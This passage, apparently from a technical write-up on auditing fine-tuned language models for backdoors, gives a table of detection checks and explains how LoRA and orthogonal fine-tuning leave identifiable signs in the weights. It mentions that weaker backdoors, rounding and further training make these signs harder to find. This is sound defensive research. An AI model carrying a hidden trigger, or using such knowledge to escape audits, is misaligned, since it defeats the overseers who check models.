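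| Train several seeds to about equal backdoor strength | LoRA's random starting values affect its weights, and a weaker backdoor may be harder to detect under any method |
| Vary the layers and the number of directions examined | Full fine-tuning may spread a behavior over more directions, and the best layer may differ |
| Change the suspected direction or add the suspected trigger, then test behavior | A feature that controls behavior in one version may only accompany it in another |

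Weight comparisons should use the complete update, not LoRA's separate factors. Tests on orthogonal fine-tunes should not rely on finding new singular values or new output directions in the full matrix.

An auditor who doesn't know how someone trained the suspect can often find out from the weights. If every changed matrix has an update of the same low rank, LoRA is a likely explanation. Orthogonal fine-tuning leaves a different sign. Since RRᵀ = I,

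WWᵀ = W₀RRᵀW₀ᵀ = W₀W₀ᵀ

so the product WWᵀ stays the same even though W has changed. Rounding the weights for storage makes both signs less exact, and any further training can erase them. HRA, which is both low-rank and orthogonal, can show both signs at once. In that case, the auditor would need to calibrate on HRA models, since neither ordinary LoRA nor ordinary OFT would be a close match.
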